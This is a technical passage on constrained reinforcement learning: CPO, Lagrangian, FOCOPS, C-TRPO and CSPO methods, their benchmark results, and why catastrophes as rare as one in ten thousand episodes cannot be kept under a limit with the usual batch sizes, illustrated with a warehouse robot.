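The estimates of g and b depend on the advantages, which CPO computes using two further neural networks, one predicting future reward and the other future cost. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much a cost advantage relies on costs the robot actually incurred later in the episode rather than on the network's predictions. Achiam and colleagues found that, with this set to 1, CPO substantially overestimated the size of b on the harder tasks and took unsafe steps. They chose 0.5 for those tasks, and 0.92 worked nearly as well. At 0.5, a cost that occurs ten steps after an action has a weight below 0.001 in the estimate for that action. If a braking decision affects costs ten steps later, CPO has to learn this almost entirely through the cost-prediction network.

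For a change x in the parameters, CPO then simplifies the problem. It treats reward and cost as straight lines and the divergence as a quadratic:

maximise gᵀx, subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here gᵀx is the sum of each parameter's change times its gradient. The divergence has no linear term because it is at its minimum, zero, when nothing changes. At the blind corner, the quadratic approximation is twice the square of the shift in probability. That gives 0.0098 for a shift of 0.07 and 0.020 for a shift of 0.10, almost exactly the true values.

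The simplified problem still has thousands of unknowns, one per parameter. CPO solves its dual, an equivalent problem whose unknowns are prices on the constraints. With one cost there are two prices: λ for divergence and ν for cost. Once CPO has them, the step is

x = (1/λ) H⁻¹(g − νb)

So ν is the rate at which CPO trades reward for cost in this update, and it plays the same part as a hand-picked penalty weight. Write q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b. When the limit affects the step, the prices are

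λ = √( (q − r²/s) / (2δ − c²/s) ) and ν = (r + λc)/s

When it doesn't, ν is 0 and λ is √(q/(2δ)).

These formulas contain H⁻¹, the inverse of H. The ant's policy network has about 4,500 parameters, so H has some 20 million entries, and inverting it at every update would be slow. CPO finds H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with the conjugate gradient method, which multiplies H by a series of vectors without computing H in full. FSRL, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning methods, stops after ten iterations, so its answer is approximate.

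Because of the simplifications, the proposed step may break the constraints, so CPO runs a line search. It tries the full step, recomputes the surrogates and the KL divergence without the straight-line and quadratic approximations, and shortens the step if any of them fails its check. FSRL multiplies the step length by 0.8 each time and makes at most ten attempts.

The line search only estimates the new policy's safety, because the robot has not yet run that policy. The estimate uses the same batch that produced the step, so it repeats any mistake in that batch. In the busy-aisle example, the line search would predict 3 catastrophes in 100,000 episodes and accept a step that actually leads to 4.

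In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross attribute CPO's errors to sampling, to the straight-line and quadratic approximations, and to the approximate inversion of H. The search for reward may make the sampling error worse, because CPO will tend to pick policies whose cost it has underestimated. Among the policies that appear to meet the limit, these seem to offer more reward for the same cost.

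When no step in the trust region can bring the policy back within the limit, CPO makes a recovery step, in the direction that reduces estimated cost fastest for a given divergence:

x = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹b

Software may introduce further differences. Before the line search, FSRL rescales the step to length 1, which discards the length that the dual produced. By default it also rescales the cost advantages to a standard deviation of 1, so b is no longer in the same units as c. If all ten attempts fail, FSRL keeps the parameters from the tenth instead of restoring the old ones. OmniSafe, another library, accepts a divergence of up to 1.5 times δ. These differences are a reason to read the code before relying on CPO's reputation for careful steps.

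### An example with two parameters

A policy with two parameters makes the calculation easy to follow. Let H be the identity matrix, so that both parameters affect the policy equally and independently. With δ = 0.01, the condition ½xᵀx ≤ 0.01 means that the step can be at most √0.02 ≈ 0.141 long. Let g = (2, 1) and b = (1, 0). Raising the first parameter increases both reward and cost, while raising the second increases reward half as much and adds no cost. With these values fixed, the step depends only on c.

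| Cost relative to the limit (c) | Step | Predicted cost relative to the limit afterwards | Predicted change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | (0.126, 0.063) | −0.074 | +0.316 |
| −0.05 | (0.050, 0.132) | 0 | +0.232 |
| +0.05 | (−0.050, 0.132) | 0 | +0.032 |
| +0.20 | (−0.141, 0) | +0.059 | −0.283 |

At c = −0.20, the policy is so far inside the limit that no step of length 0.141 can reach it. The limit is inactive, so ν is 0 and CPO steps in the direction of g.

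At c = −0.05, the same step would break the limit. CPO instead raises the first parameter by 0.05, which uses up all the slack, and changes the second as far as the trust region still allows. The constraint's multiplier ν is 1.62.

At c = +0.05, the policy is over the limit. CPO has to lower the first parameter by 0.05, but it can still raise the second enough for a small gain in reward. The constraint's Lagrange multiplier is now 2.38.

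At c = +0.20, the largest possible reduction in cost is 0.141, so no step is feasible. The recovery step makes that reduction and leaves the policy 0.059 over the limit. If the gradients stay the same, the next ordinary update can remove the remaining excess.

In the two middle cases CPO aims exactly at the limit, so any error in the wrong direction makes the new policy unsafe. Suppose that at c = +0.05 the true b is (1, 0) but the estimate is (2, 0). CPO then lowers the first parameter by only 0.025, which leaves the policy 0.025 over the limit. Achiam and colleagues saw overestimates of b lead to unsafe steps, perhaps in this way.

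Anyone who recomputes these numbers from the CPO paper may get different ones, because its problem statement has the factor ½ in front of xᵀHx but its closed-form solution, Theorem 2, leaves it out. Achiam's (2021) dissertation, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeats the theorem in the same form. Without the ½, the longest step is 0.1 instead of 0.141, and CPO would start recovery at c = +0.12 even though a feasible step exists. The formulas above keep the ½, as does FSRL's code. Leaving it out makes the steps shorter than intended, which is inconvenient but probably not dangerous.

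### How Lagrangian methods differ

A Lagrangian method also moves in the direction H⁻¹(g − νb), at least in the version that Achiam and colleagues built for comparison, which had the same trust region as CPO. It differs in where ν comes from. CPO calculates ν afresh in every update. The Lagrangian method keeps the previous value and adjusts it:

new ν = old ν + α × (J_C(π) − d), or 0 if that is negative

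Here α is a learning rate, which Achiam and colleagues set to 0.01 after trying 0.001 as well.

In the example at c = +0.05, the Lagrangian step is identical to CPO's if ν happens to be 2.38. If ν is still close to 0 because the policy was safe until recently, the Lagrangian method takes the step (0.126, 0.063), which moves the policy from 0.05 over the limit to 0.176 over. At a constant excess of 0.05, ν rises by only 0.0005 per update and would need about 4,800 updates to reach 2.38. At an excess of 10, which in Ant-Circle would mean twice the permitted cost, ν would need 24 updates.

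The delay can also make the method too cautious. Suppose earlier violations have pushed ν up to 5 and the policy is now safely inside the limit, at c = −0.20. The method takes the step (−0.134, 0.045), which needlessly loses 0.224 of reward, whereas CPO would have gained 0.316.

But the carried-over weight has the advantage of reflecting many batches, so one unlucky batch changes it very little. CPO's ν depends on a single batch and can jump from 0 to 2.38 and back from one update to the next. This may partly explain why Ray and colleagues found that CPO did poorly compared with Lagrangian methods. Achiam himself writes in his dissertation that the early comparison only suggests an edge for CPO and that "the story is complicated".

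His later work with colleagues improved the Lagrangian rule. The ordinary rule adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control. PID Lagrangian methods add a proportional term, which reacts immediately to the size of the present violation, and a derivative term, which reacts to rising costs even when they are below the limit. In their experiments, the proportional term damped the swings in cost, and the derivative term could prevent overshooting. All three terms respond only to measured costs.

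### Two ways to change the step

Zhang and colleagues' FOCOPS avoids both the quadratic approximation and the inversion of H. It first works out the best new policy as if the network could represent any policy. To do this, it multiplies the old probability of each action by exp((A − νA_C)/λ), where A is the reward advantage, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. At the blind corner, suppose keeping speed has a reward advantage of 0.1 and slowing down has one of −0.1, with the same cost advantages as before and λ = 0.7. The probability of slowing down then falls from 0.50 to 0.43 if ν = 0, but rises to 0.57 if ν = 10. FOCOPS then trains the real network towards these target probabilities by ordinary gradient steps. It leaves out states in which the policy has already moved too far, and it stops when the average divergence exceeds δ. In theory, each update should solve the dual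 to find λ and ν, as in CPO, and the ideal policy then has the same worst-case bound as CPO's. But that takes too much computation, so in practice the designer picks a constant λ by trial and FOCOPS adjusts ν by the Lagrangian rule. FOCOPS is simpler than CPO and removes two sources of error, but the sampling error and the delay in ν remain.

C-TRPO makes the trust region depend on the cost limit. It is named after trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which is essentially CPO without a cost constraint. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) argues that CPO oscillates across its limit because its cost estimates are noisy and because the limit has no influence until the policy is close to it. C-TRPO adds a barrier to the KL divergence, a term that grows steeply as the remaining slack m shrinks. With the barrier used in the paper's experiments, H becomes H + (β/m)bbᵀ,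 where β here is the barrier's strength, set to 1. Cost-raising directions therefore use up more of the allowance δ. With the numbers of the two-parameter example unchanged, the step at a slack of 0.05 is (0.012, 0.130), which uses about a quarter of the slack, while CPO's step uses all of it. At a slack of 0.20 the step is (0.037, 0.110), so C-TRPO gains less reward than CPO even when the policy is further from the limit. With exact costs and a safe start, the ideal version would never leave the safe region. The practical version relies on estimates and can leave it. It then reduces cost alone until the estimate falls to 80% of the limit, which keeps it from crossing straight back. The paper's worst-case bound has the same form as CPO's, with δ reduced by the barrier's share of the allowance. In the step at a slack of 0.05, that share is about 15%, which lowers the permitted excess from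 about 5,600 to about 5,200.

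## Counting the updates a training run needs

At its usual settings, CPO's guarantee allows an excess cost of about 5,600 after any update, so evidence that CPO stays within a cost limit has to come from training runs. Published runs typically last between a few hundred and a couple of thousand updates, and the agent incurs costs frequently during them. For the guarantee to be useful in the warehouse, training would need more than a million updates.

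### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues used Gather tasks as well as circle-running tasks such as Ant-Circle. In Gather, a robot earns 10 points for each apple and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. They trained a simple point robot and the four-legged ant on both kinds of task, and a humanoid on Circle only. They did ten training runs per task for the ant and the humanoid and five for the point robot, each with a different random seed.

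The ant trained with the Lagrangian method learned to run at around update 350, after 35 million steps, or 70,000 episodes. Collecting that much experience is easy in a simulator but not on a real robot.

CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in all five tasks, and almost exactly on it in the two tasks with the point. The Lagrangian method often went well above or below the limit before settling. TRPO, which ignores costs, exceeded the limit in every task, so CPO was not safe merely because the tasks were easy.

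A policy whose cost hovers around the limit sometimes exceeds it, which hardly matters when the excess is small. An eleventh step outside an arbitrary strip does little harm, and a warehouse robot that causes 1.1 catastrophes in 10,000 episodes is not much worse than one that causes 1.0. But CPO can keep the cost this close to the limit only if its batches measure the cost precisely enough. In Point-Gather, episodes last 15 steps, so a batch holds about 3,300 episodes and, at the limit, about 330 bombs. If the robot hits bombs independently, the count varies by chance by about 5% from batch to batch, which is precise enough to distinguish a rate of 0.12 bombs per episode from 0.10.

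### CPO on a larger set of tasks

The Safety Gym study by Ray and colleagues was a harder test. A point, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding danger zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. With two levels of difficulty, this made 18 tasks. The layout changed at the start of every episode. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit was 25 unsafe steps per episode.

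The point and the car trained for 10 million steps in batches of 30,000, or about 333 updates. Doggo trained for 100 million steps in batches of 60,000, or about 1,670 updates. Each method had three runs per task.

The table gives the return at the end of training and, after the slash, the cost above the limit. Ray and colleagues scaled both so that PPO, a popular training method that ignores costs, scores 1. An excess cost of 0.5 is therefore half of PPO's. TRPO-Lagrangian is TRPO with an adjustable cost weight.

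| Tasks | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point (6) | 1.01 / 0.35 | 0.57 / 0.01 | 1.44 / 0.98 |
| Car (6) | 0.79 / 0.36 | 0.37 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.91 |
| Doggo (6) | 0.55 / 1.07 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.69 / 1.51 |
| All 18 | 0.78 / 0.59 | 0.33 / 0.02 | 1.09 / 1.13 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the excess. On Doggo it did slightly worse than PPO, which has no safety constraint, but better than TRPO, the method CPO is built on. The Lagrangian method removed nearly all of the excess on every robot. This is less impressive on Doggo, where its return of 0.05 means the robot barely did the task.

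CPO also had the higher cost over the whole of training, averaging 0.65 per step on the same scale, compared with 0.27 for TRPO-Lagrangian. It should have done better on this measure in particular, because it was designed to be safe at every update.

Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that these tasks are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out cost shaping, which provided a safety margin in 2017. Relying on a single batch may also have hurt CPO, since a batch for the point or the car held only 30 episodes, each with a different layout. They caution that they tuned every method by hand and that better settings may exist.

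They also point out a limitation that better settings would not remove. Methods like CPO that learn only from fresh data, without a model of the world or a store of past experience, "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons mostly use Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with runs of 10 million steps and the same limit of 25. Milosevic and colleagues tested C-TRPO, which tightens the trust region near the limit, against nine other methods on eight tasks, with five runs each. Besides final cost, they measured cost regret, which is the cost above the limit summed over all updates. Two successive policies with costs of 30 and 20 average 25 but have a regret of 5, because a later cost below the limit doesn't cancel the earlier violation.

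Averaged over the tasks, C-TRPO finished within the limit and CPO did not. C-TRPO also had much lower regret than the other high-return methods. The Lagrangian version of TRPO finished within the limit too, but exceeded it more than C-TRPO did during training. P3O, a penalty method, had the lowest regret of all but earned less reward.

Part of C-TRPO's advantage could have come from its recovery rule, which reduces cost until the estimate falls to 80% of the limit. Milosevic and colleagues therefore tested CPO with the rule and C-TRPO without it. CPO improved, but C-TRPO still had lower regret, so the altered trust region does help. When they added noise to C-TRPO's cost predictions on the ant, regret rose with the amount of noise.

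Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, tried to shorten the time that a Lagrangian method spends above the limit after a violation. Their method uses a temporary addition to the cost weight ν:

weight used = ν + κ × excess / ‖b‖²

Here ‖b‖ is the length of the cost gradient and κ is a fraction between 0 and 1. The formula divides by the squared length because a small step is enough to bring the cost down when the gradient is steep. With κ = 0.3 and an excess of 5, the addition is 0.015 if the gradient has length 10, and 1.5 if it has length 1. The addition disappears once the policy is back within the limit, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

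Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 methods on nine tasks, with five runs per task. Each run had 500 batches of 20,000 steps. The table shows the average cost over the last 100 batches for four of the methods on seven of the tasks, with the return in brackets. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with an adjustable cost weight.

| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 19.6 (3,056) | 18.0 (3,043) | 24.3 (3,134) | 24.5 (3,232) |
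| Humanoid | 18.3 (6,213) | 15.9 (5,451) | 25.5 (6,415) | 18.0 (6,497) |
| Hopper | 28.1 (1,639) | 23.2 (1,597) | 22.6 (607) | 7.1 (1,692) |
| Car, buttons | 33.3 (0.9) | 34.8 (0.7) | 25.8 (0.5) | 23.4 (0.7) |
| Car, goals | 27.4 (26.7) | 28.3 (23.1) | 26.8 (27.7) | 24.0 (27.1) |
| Point, buttons | 25.0 (7.0) | 28.9 (6.5) | 24.1 (9.1) | 24.4 (10.2) |
| Point, goals | 26.9 (22.6) | 24.8 (19.3) | 22.0 (21.8) | 23.7 (23.8) |

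CPO finished over the limit on four of these seven tasks, by at most a third. CSPO finished within the limit on all nine tasks in the study. C-TRPO finished over it on three. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Milosevic and colleagues reported an average across tasks, which can be below the limit even when some tasks are above it.

I would not read much into small differences in this table.

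Belouadah and colleagues tuned CSPO's κ by task type, setting it to 0.85 for the running tasks and 0.3 for the navigation tasks. A designer with a new task would have to tune it again. All four methods scored close to zero on the car's button task, so none of them had learned it well.

Belouadah and colleagues also measured how long CSPO took to get back under the limit after a violation. On the ant, the humanoid and a running robot called HalfCheetah, recovery took between 2 and 7 updates on average, depending on the task and on how steep the cost gradient was. If episodes last 1,000 steps, as in Safety Gym, a batch holds 20 of them and a recovery takes roughly 50 to 150 episodes. That is quick for these benchmarks, but it assumes that the algorithm detects the violation at once, and the paper lists noisy gradients from sparse costs among the method's limitations.

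### How often costs occur in these tests

The next table shows how many costs an average batch contains when a policy is exactly at its limit. The counts do not include the effects of discounting or cost shaping, and the CSPO comparison is based on an assumed episode length of 1,000 steps.

| Test | Episodes per batch | Limit per episode | Costs per batch at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 770 to 1,000 | 5 | 3,800 to 5,000 |
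| Ant-Circle | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Point-Gather | 3,300 | 0.1 | 330 |
| Ant-Gather | 200 | 0.2 | 40 |
| Safety Gym, point and car | 30 | 25 | 750 |
| Safety Gym, Doggo | 60 | 25 | 1,500 |
| CSPO comparison | 20 | 25 | 500 |
| Warehouse | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

Ant-Gather, the test with the sparsest costs, still produces 8,000 times as many costs per batch as the warehouse. Longer runs don't make up the difference, because even over 10 million steps, a warehouse robot with exactly the tolerated rate of catastrophes has a 37% chance of having none. The benchmark results are also too imprecise, since the narrowest margins of error in the CSPO comparison are about 0.2 costs per episode, 2,000 times the warehouse limit.

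The benchmarks are good evidence about frequent, mild violations. For those, several methods get within a few units of the cost limit in about 500 updates, and the better ones stay under it. The results don't show whether any of these methods can stay within a limit of one in 10,000.

### Constrained training of language models

Researchers have used the same approach to make language models refuse dangerous requests. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), people compared pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. One network learned from these comparisons to predict a reward for helpfulness, and another to predict a cost for harm. A Lagrangian method then trained the language model, treating each answer as one episode, to raise the average reward while keeping the average cost under a limit.

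After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53% to about 2.5%. A constraint on the average suits this kind of problem because the early batches contained many harmful answers to learn from. The final rate is still about 250 times the warehouse tolerance.

These learned costs introduce a problem that the warehouse doesn't have, because they can be negative. Suppose that the cost network gives a clearly harmless answer −1 and a dangerous one +5, and that the limit on the average is 0. A model that gives 90 harmless answers and 10 dangerous ones has an average cost of

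(90 × (−1) + 10 × 5) / 100 = −0.4

The policy in the example meets the limit on average cost although one answer in ten is dangerous, because very safe answers offset the dangerous ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) identified this as a weakness of constraints on the average and proposed rectified policy optimisation (RePO). RePO counts only the positive part of each cost, so a very safe answer to one prompt can't offset an unsafe answer to another. In the example, the rectified average is 10 × 5 / 100 = 0.5, which exceeds the limit.

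In the warehouse, a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, so there are no negative costs to offset a catastrophe. Rectifying the cost would therefore change nothing, and catastrophes would remain just as rare in the data.

### What a useful guarantee would cost

Since no benchmark covers rare catastrophes, a designer might want to fall back on the theory and make the steps small enough for CPO's guarantee to be useful. Suppose that the guarantee should cap the added risk at 0.0001, so that no policy in training has a cost return above twice the limit. By Proposition 2, this requires

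√(2δ) × γε_C / (1 − γ)² ≤ 0.0001

With γ = 0.995 and ε_C = 1, √(2δ) can be at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, so δ has to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ instead of 0.01. Step length is proportional to √δ, so each step would be about 56 million times shorter than usual. At the blind corner, an ordinary update could raise the probability of slowing down from 0.50 to 0.57, but an update this small could raise it only to 0.5000000013. That change would be lost to rounding in the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use.

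This calculation is too pessimistic because it keeps ε_C at 1 however small the step is. ε_C is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, and under the old policy that average is zero. If the two policies are nearly the same in a state, the average there is close to zero. In the warehouse, cost advantages lie between −1 and 1, so ε_C is at most twice the largest total variation between the policies in any state.

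Suppose now that the KL divergence is at most δ in every state, and not just on average. By Pinsker's inequality the total variation is then at most √(δ/2) everywhere, which makes ε_C at most √(2δ). The condition becomes

2δγ / (1 − γ)² ≤ 0.0001

and δ can be as large as 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. Steps are then about 2,800 times shorter than usual, and the probability at the blind corner can go from 0.50 to 0.500025.

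If training has to cover the same distance as before, 500 ordinary updates turn into 1.4 million. For the warehouse robot, assumed to make ten decisions per second, the difference looks like this:

| | Ordinary steps | Guaranteed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 500 | 1.4 million |
| Episodes | 25,000 | 70 million |
| Driving time for one robot | 29 days | about 220 years |
| Catastrophes at the tolerated rate | 2.5 | 7,000 |

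A thousand robots in parallel could do the driving in under three months. They would still run down 7,000 people if catastrophes occurred at the tolerated rate throughout training. Training this carefully only makes sense in a simulator, where there are no people for a guarantee on every intermediate policy to protect.

The figure of 1.4 million depends on the path from the first policy to the last having a fixed length. Ordinary updates follow noisy gradients and partly undo one another, so a run with tiny steps could take a straighter path and need fewer of them. The designer could also try to save data by collecting smaller batches, since random errors in many tiny steps tend to cancel out. But Proposition 2 assumes exact averages, so using smaller batches would lose the guarantee that the tiny steps were meant to provide.

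It is also hard to keep the updated policy close to the previous one in every state, because CPO's trust region limits only the average divergence across states. A designer could check any individual state that a simulator can produce, but not all of them.

Discounting weakens this guarantee just as it weakens a discounted limit. Giving costs their own discount factor of 0.9999 would nearly remove the distortion, but the same calculation then gives steps 140,000 times shorter and about 71 million updates.

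A bound made for episodes of exactly 1,000 steps does better than that. Suppose the total variation between the policies is at most x in every state. By step t, the chance that their paths have separated is at most tx. Where they have separated, the surrogate's estimate of the next action's effect can be off by at most 2x, so the error at step t is at most 2tx². Over 1,000 steps this adds up to about 1,000,000x², and keeping it below 0.0001 requires x to be 0.00001. Each update is then about 7,000 times smaller than an ordinary shift of 0.07, and training takes 3.5 million updates, even without discounting. Millions of updates are therefore needed because the guarantee must hold for any environment, including one where a slight change in behaviour early on leads the robot somewhere much more dangerous, and not just because of how CPO handles discounting.

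### What convergence theory adds

Proposition 2 is about a single update, whereas convergence theory is about how many updates an algorithm needs before its policy is close to the best one that stays within the limit.

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) presents an algorithm with no cost weight. When the estimated cost exceeds the limit by more than a small tolerance, the algorithm updates the policy only to reduce cost, and otherwise only to raise reward. For problems with a finite number of states and actions, Xu, Liang and Lan proved that after N updates both the lost reward and the excess cost are at most a constant divided by √N, where the constant depends on the problem. If the constant were 1, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.1 would take 100 updates, and guaranteeing at most 0.0001 would take 100 million.

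The theory is weaker for neural networks. Belouadah and colleagues prove that an idealised version of CSPO gets within ε of a point where no small change improves the policy, with a constraint violation of at most ε, in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁶. Halving ε multiplies this bound on steps by 64. Such a point need not be the best policy. For C-TRPO, Milosevic and colleagues show that a version with exact gradients and infinitely small steps stays within the limit and reaches the best safe policy. They did not analyse the case where the algorithm has to estimate its quantities from finite data.

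All of these are upper bounds, and real runs are usually much faster. A harder obstacle to dismiss is the slack of the safest policy, meaning the distance between its cost return and the limit. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) showed in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* that the data an algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy that strictly meets its limit grows, in the worst case, with 1/(εζ)², where ε is the loss of reward the designer accepts and ζ is the slack. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better on every problem.

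A simple argument shows where the product εζ comes from. Suppose that training has found a good policy, but that its cost return may be over the limit by as much as e. To be certain of meeting the limit, the designer can use the safest policy in a fraction of episodes, chosen at random. The fraction has to be

e / (e + ζ)

In the warehouse, the safest policy is to stand still, which causes no catastrophes, so ζ equals the full limit of 0.0001. If the uncertainty e is also 0.0001, the robot has to stand still in half its episodes and loses half its reward. To lose no more than 5% (ε = 0.05), the designer has to know the probability of a catastrophe to within about 5 in a million, or roughly εζ. The number of trials needed to estimate an average grows with the inverse square of the allowed error.

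For the warehouse, the worst-case formula overstates the data needed. It allows for costs that vary a great deal from one episode to the next, but a cost that is nearly always 0 varies very little. With p near 0.0001, a precision of 5 in a million takes about 3.6 million episodes, rather than the 36 billion given by 1/(εζ)². Judging a single policy would still take 72,000 ordinary batches.

A small slack can also slow down a Lagrangian method, because the right cost weight may be very large. In theory the weight can be as high as the difference in reward between the best policy within the limit and the safest one, divided by the slack. If that difference is 10 and the slack is 0.0001, the weight can be as high as 100,000. If the policy is at twice the tolerated rate and the algorithm has an exact estimate of that rate, a learning rate of 0.01 raises the weight by 0.000001 per update, so reaching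 100,000 would take 100 billion updates. The designer can fix this by multiplying the cost and the limit by 10,000, which reduces the number of updates to 1,000.

Rescaling can't fix the lack of data, because it changes the slack and the random errors by the same factor. Costs are never negative, so a policy's slack can't exceed the limit, and a stricter limit leaves less room for error. The designer can get more room only by constraining a more frequent event. For example, a limit of 0.1 near misses per episode allows a slack of up to 0.1, a thousand times what the limit on catastrophes allows. This substitution works only while near misses remain a reliable guide to catastrophes.

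## What an update does when its data contain no catastrophe

Estimating the risk of one warehouse policy to within 5 in a million would take 72,000 ordinary batches, but CPO changes the policy after every batch of 50 episodes. If the policy has catastrophes at the tolerated rate of one episode in 10,000, the chance of a batch containing none is 0.9999⁵⁰, or 99.5%. At ten times that rate, the chance is still 95%.

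### An update from an empty batch

When a batch contains no catastrophe, every recorded cost is 0, so the estimated cost return is also 0. If the limit is 0.0001, then c, the estimate minus the limit, is −0.0001, and CPO treats the policy as safe whatever its true risk.

When a batch contains no recorded costs, the cost gradient b depends entirely on the cost network's predictions. If the network predicts zero everywhere, every cost advantage is zero and so is b. If its predictions differ from state to state, b is not exactly zero, but it reflects only what the network learned from earlier batches, plus its errors.

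The limit then has no effect on the update. Achiam and colleagues show that when every step in the trust region meets the cost constraint, removing the constraint does not change the solution. With b = 0, no step changes the estimated cost, so the multiplier ν is 0 and CPO takes the same step as TRPO, which ignores costs.

The line search can't detect when a step makes the robot more dangerous, because it recomputes the cost surrogate from the same advantages and gets 0 for every step it tries. It shortens a step only if the step changes the policy too much or fails to raise the estimated reward.

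A Lagrangian method has the same problem. Its weight ν multiplies b, so when b is 0, even a very large ν has no effect.

FSRL's version of CPO rescales the cost advantages by default, which would turn tiny errors in the cost network into a cost gradient, b, of normal size. CPO could then restrict the policy in a direction unrelated to risk.

Suppose that, in the earlier two-parameter example, raising the first parameter makes the robot drive faster, and each increase of 0.1 adds 0.0001 to the true probability of a catastrophe. The policy starts exactly at the tolerated rate of 1 in 10,000. If CPO had the true gradient, it would take the step (0, 0.141), which gains 0.141 of reward at no extra risk. With a batch that contains no catastrophe, it instead takes the step (0.126, 0.063), which gains 0.316 of reward but raises the risk to 2.3 in 10,000.

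If the reward gradient stays the same, ten such updates bring the risk to about 14 in 10,000. There is a 72% chance that none of the ten batches contains a catastrophe, in which case nothing in the data would have slowed this down.

### An update from a batch with one catastrophe

At the tolerated rate, about one batch in 200 contains a catastrophe. That batch's estimated cost return is 1/50 = 0.02, two hundred times the limit. The estimate would be just as high if the true risk were one in a million, because a batch of 50 episodes can only give estimates of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on.

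This is why tightening the limit has almost no effect. For any limit above 0 and below 0.02, an empty batch is within the limit and a batch with one catastrophe is over it. Lowering d from 0.0001 to 0.00001 reduces the slack in an empty batch, but the slack doesn't matter when b is 0. After a catastrophe, it changes c from 0.0199 to 0.01999. But on Ant-Circle, lowering the limit from 10 to 8 would have an effect, because the cost estimates from its batches are precise enough to distinguish 8 from 10.

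CPO now makes either a correction that leaves some room for reward or a recovery step that ignores reward, depending on how steep the estimated cost gradient is. In both cases, one episode determines the direction. One setting controls how far back costs count. If it is 0.5, as in Achiam and colleagues' harder tasks, and the cost network predicts nothing, the last five actions before the collision carry 97% of the weight. At ten decisions per second, those actions cover half a second of driving, but the real mistake may have been entering the aisle too fast several seconds earlier. If the setting is 1, every action since the start of the episode gets almost equal blame, though most were harmless.

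CPO can also reduce the estimate without making the robot safer. It only has to make the recorded actions less likely in the recorded states, whether or not those actions caused the accident.

The next batch will probably contain no catastrophe, so the cost estimate returns to 0 and CPO goes back to steps based only on reward. C-TRPO's longer recovery would also end after one update.

The estimates are correct on average, since 199 zeros and one 0.02 average to 0.0001. But CPO's responses to them don't balance out, because the trust region caps the size of every step. A catastrophe that makes the estimate 200 times too high can't produce a correction 200 times as large. In the two-parameter example, the best recovery step lowers the first parameter by 0.141, only slightly more than the 0.126 that a single reward step adds.

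If reward keeps favouring faster driving, the risk therefore stops rising only when nearly half of all batches contain a catastrophe. With 50 episodes per batch, this happens at a risk of about 1.3% per episode, roughly 130 times the tolerance. In a real task the reward for driving faster would probably level off sooner, and the risk would then stop rising for that reason rather than because of the limit.

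### How many failures an estimate needs

If each of n episodes has a catastrophe with probability p, the number of catastrophes averages np. Its standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)), which is practically √(np) when p is small. Dividing the second by the first gives the relative error of the estimate:

1/√(np)

The relative precision of an estimated catastrophe probability depends on the expected number of catastrophes in the data, so the estimate can be imprecise even with many episodes. If a catastrophe is ten times rarer, estimating its probability with the same relative error takes ten times as many episodes.

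The table shows this for the warehouse at the tolerated rate, with episodes of 100 seconds.

| Episodes in batch | Expected catastrophes | Chance of none | Relative error | Driving time for one robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 | 99.5% | 1,400% | 83 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 320% | 28 hours |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 100% | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 32% | 116 days |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically 0 | 10% | 3.2 years |

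### What the training log looks like

Over 500 updates at the tolerated rate, a plot of the estimated cost is a flat line at zero with two or three isolated spikes, and there is an 8% chance that it has none. Nearly every spike reaches exactly 0.02, so the true risk can't be estimated from a spike's height. It can be estimated only from how often spikes occur, which takes many updates. The probability of three catastrophes in 250 updates is about 9% at the tolerated rate and about 8% at five times that rate, so a designer who finds three in the log can hardly tell which rate is the true one.

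Meanwhile the reward curve may be rising steadily, and the run looks like a success.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling and measured how its true failure rate changed during the training run. They took 50 versions of it from different points in training, leaving out the early period when it fell often, and ran each version for 160,000 episodes. The 8 million episodes took 231 days of processor time.

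Some later versions of the humanoid fell more often than earlier ones, and taking the final version would not have given a reliable humanoid. Uesato and colleagues contrast this uneven progress with ordinary return, which usually rises fairly steadily over training. They attribute it to the scarcity of falls in training, which meant that training did little to reduce the chance of falling.

This explanation fits what happens in an update when the batch contains no falls, but the researchers did not test it, for example by training another humanoid on data with more falls. Some of the unevenness may also be due to chance. A version that falls once in 100,000 episodes will fall only 1.6 times on average in 160,000, and two of the versions never fell, so the ranking of the best versions is unreliable.

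The training method, which was not CPO, gave a large negative reward for a fall and reused stored experience, but this was not enough to make reliability improve steadily. Uesato and colleagues also observe that constrained methods such as CPO address frequent costs and were not designed for violations caused by rare events.

### Collecting larger batches

The designer could collect more data before each update, but would need 100,000 episodes per batch, 2,000 times the usual number, to expect ten catastrophes at the tolerated rate. A run of 500 updates would then take 50 million episodes. Real robots would have to drive for about 160 years and would run over 5,000 people.

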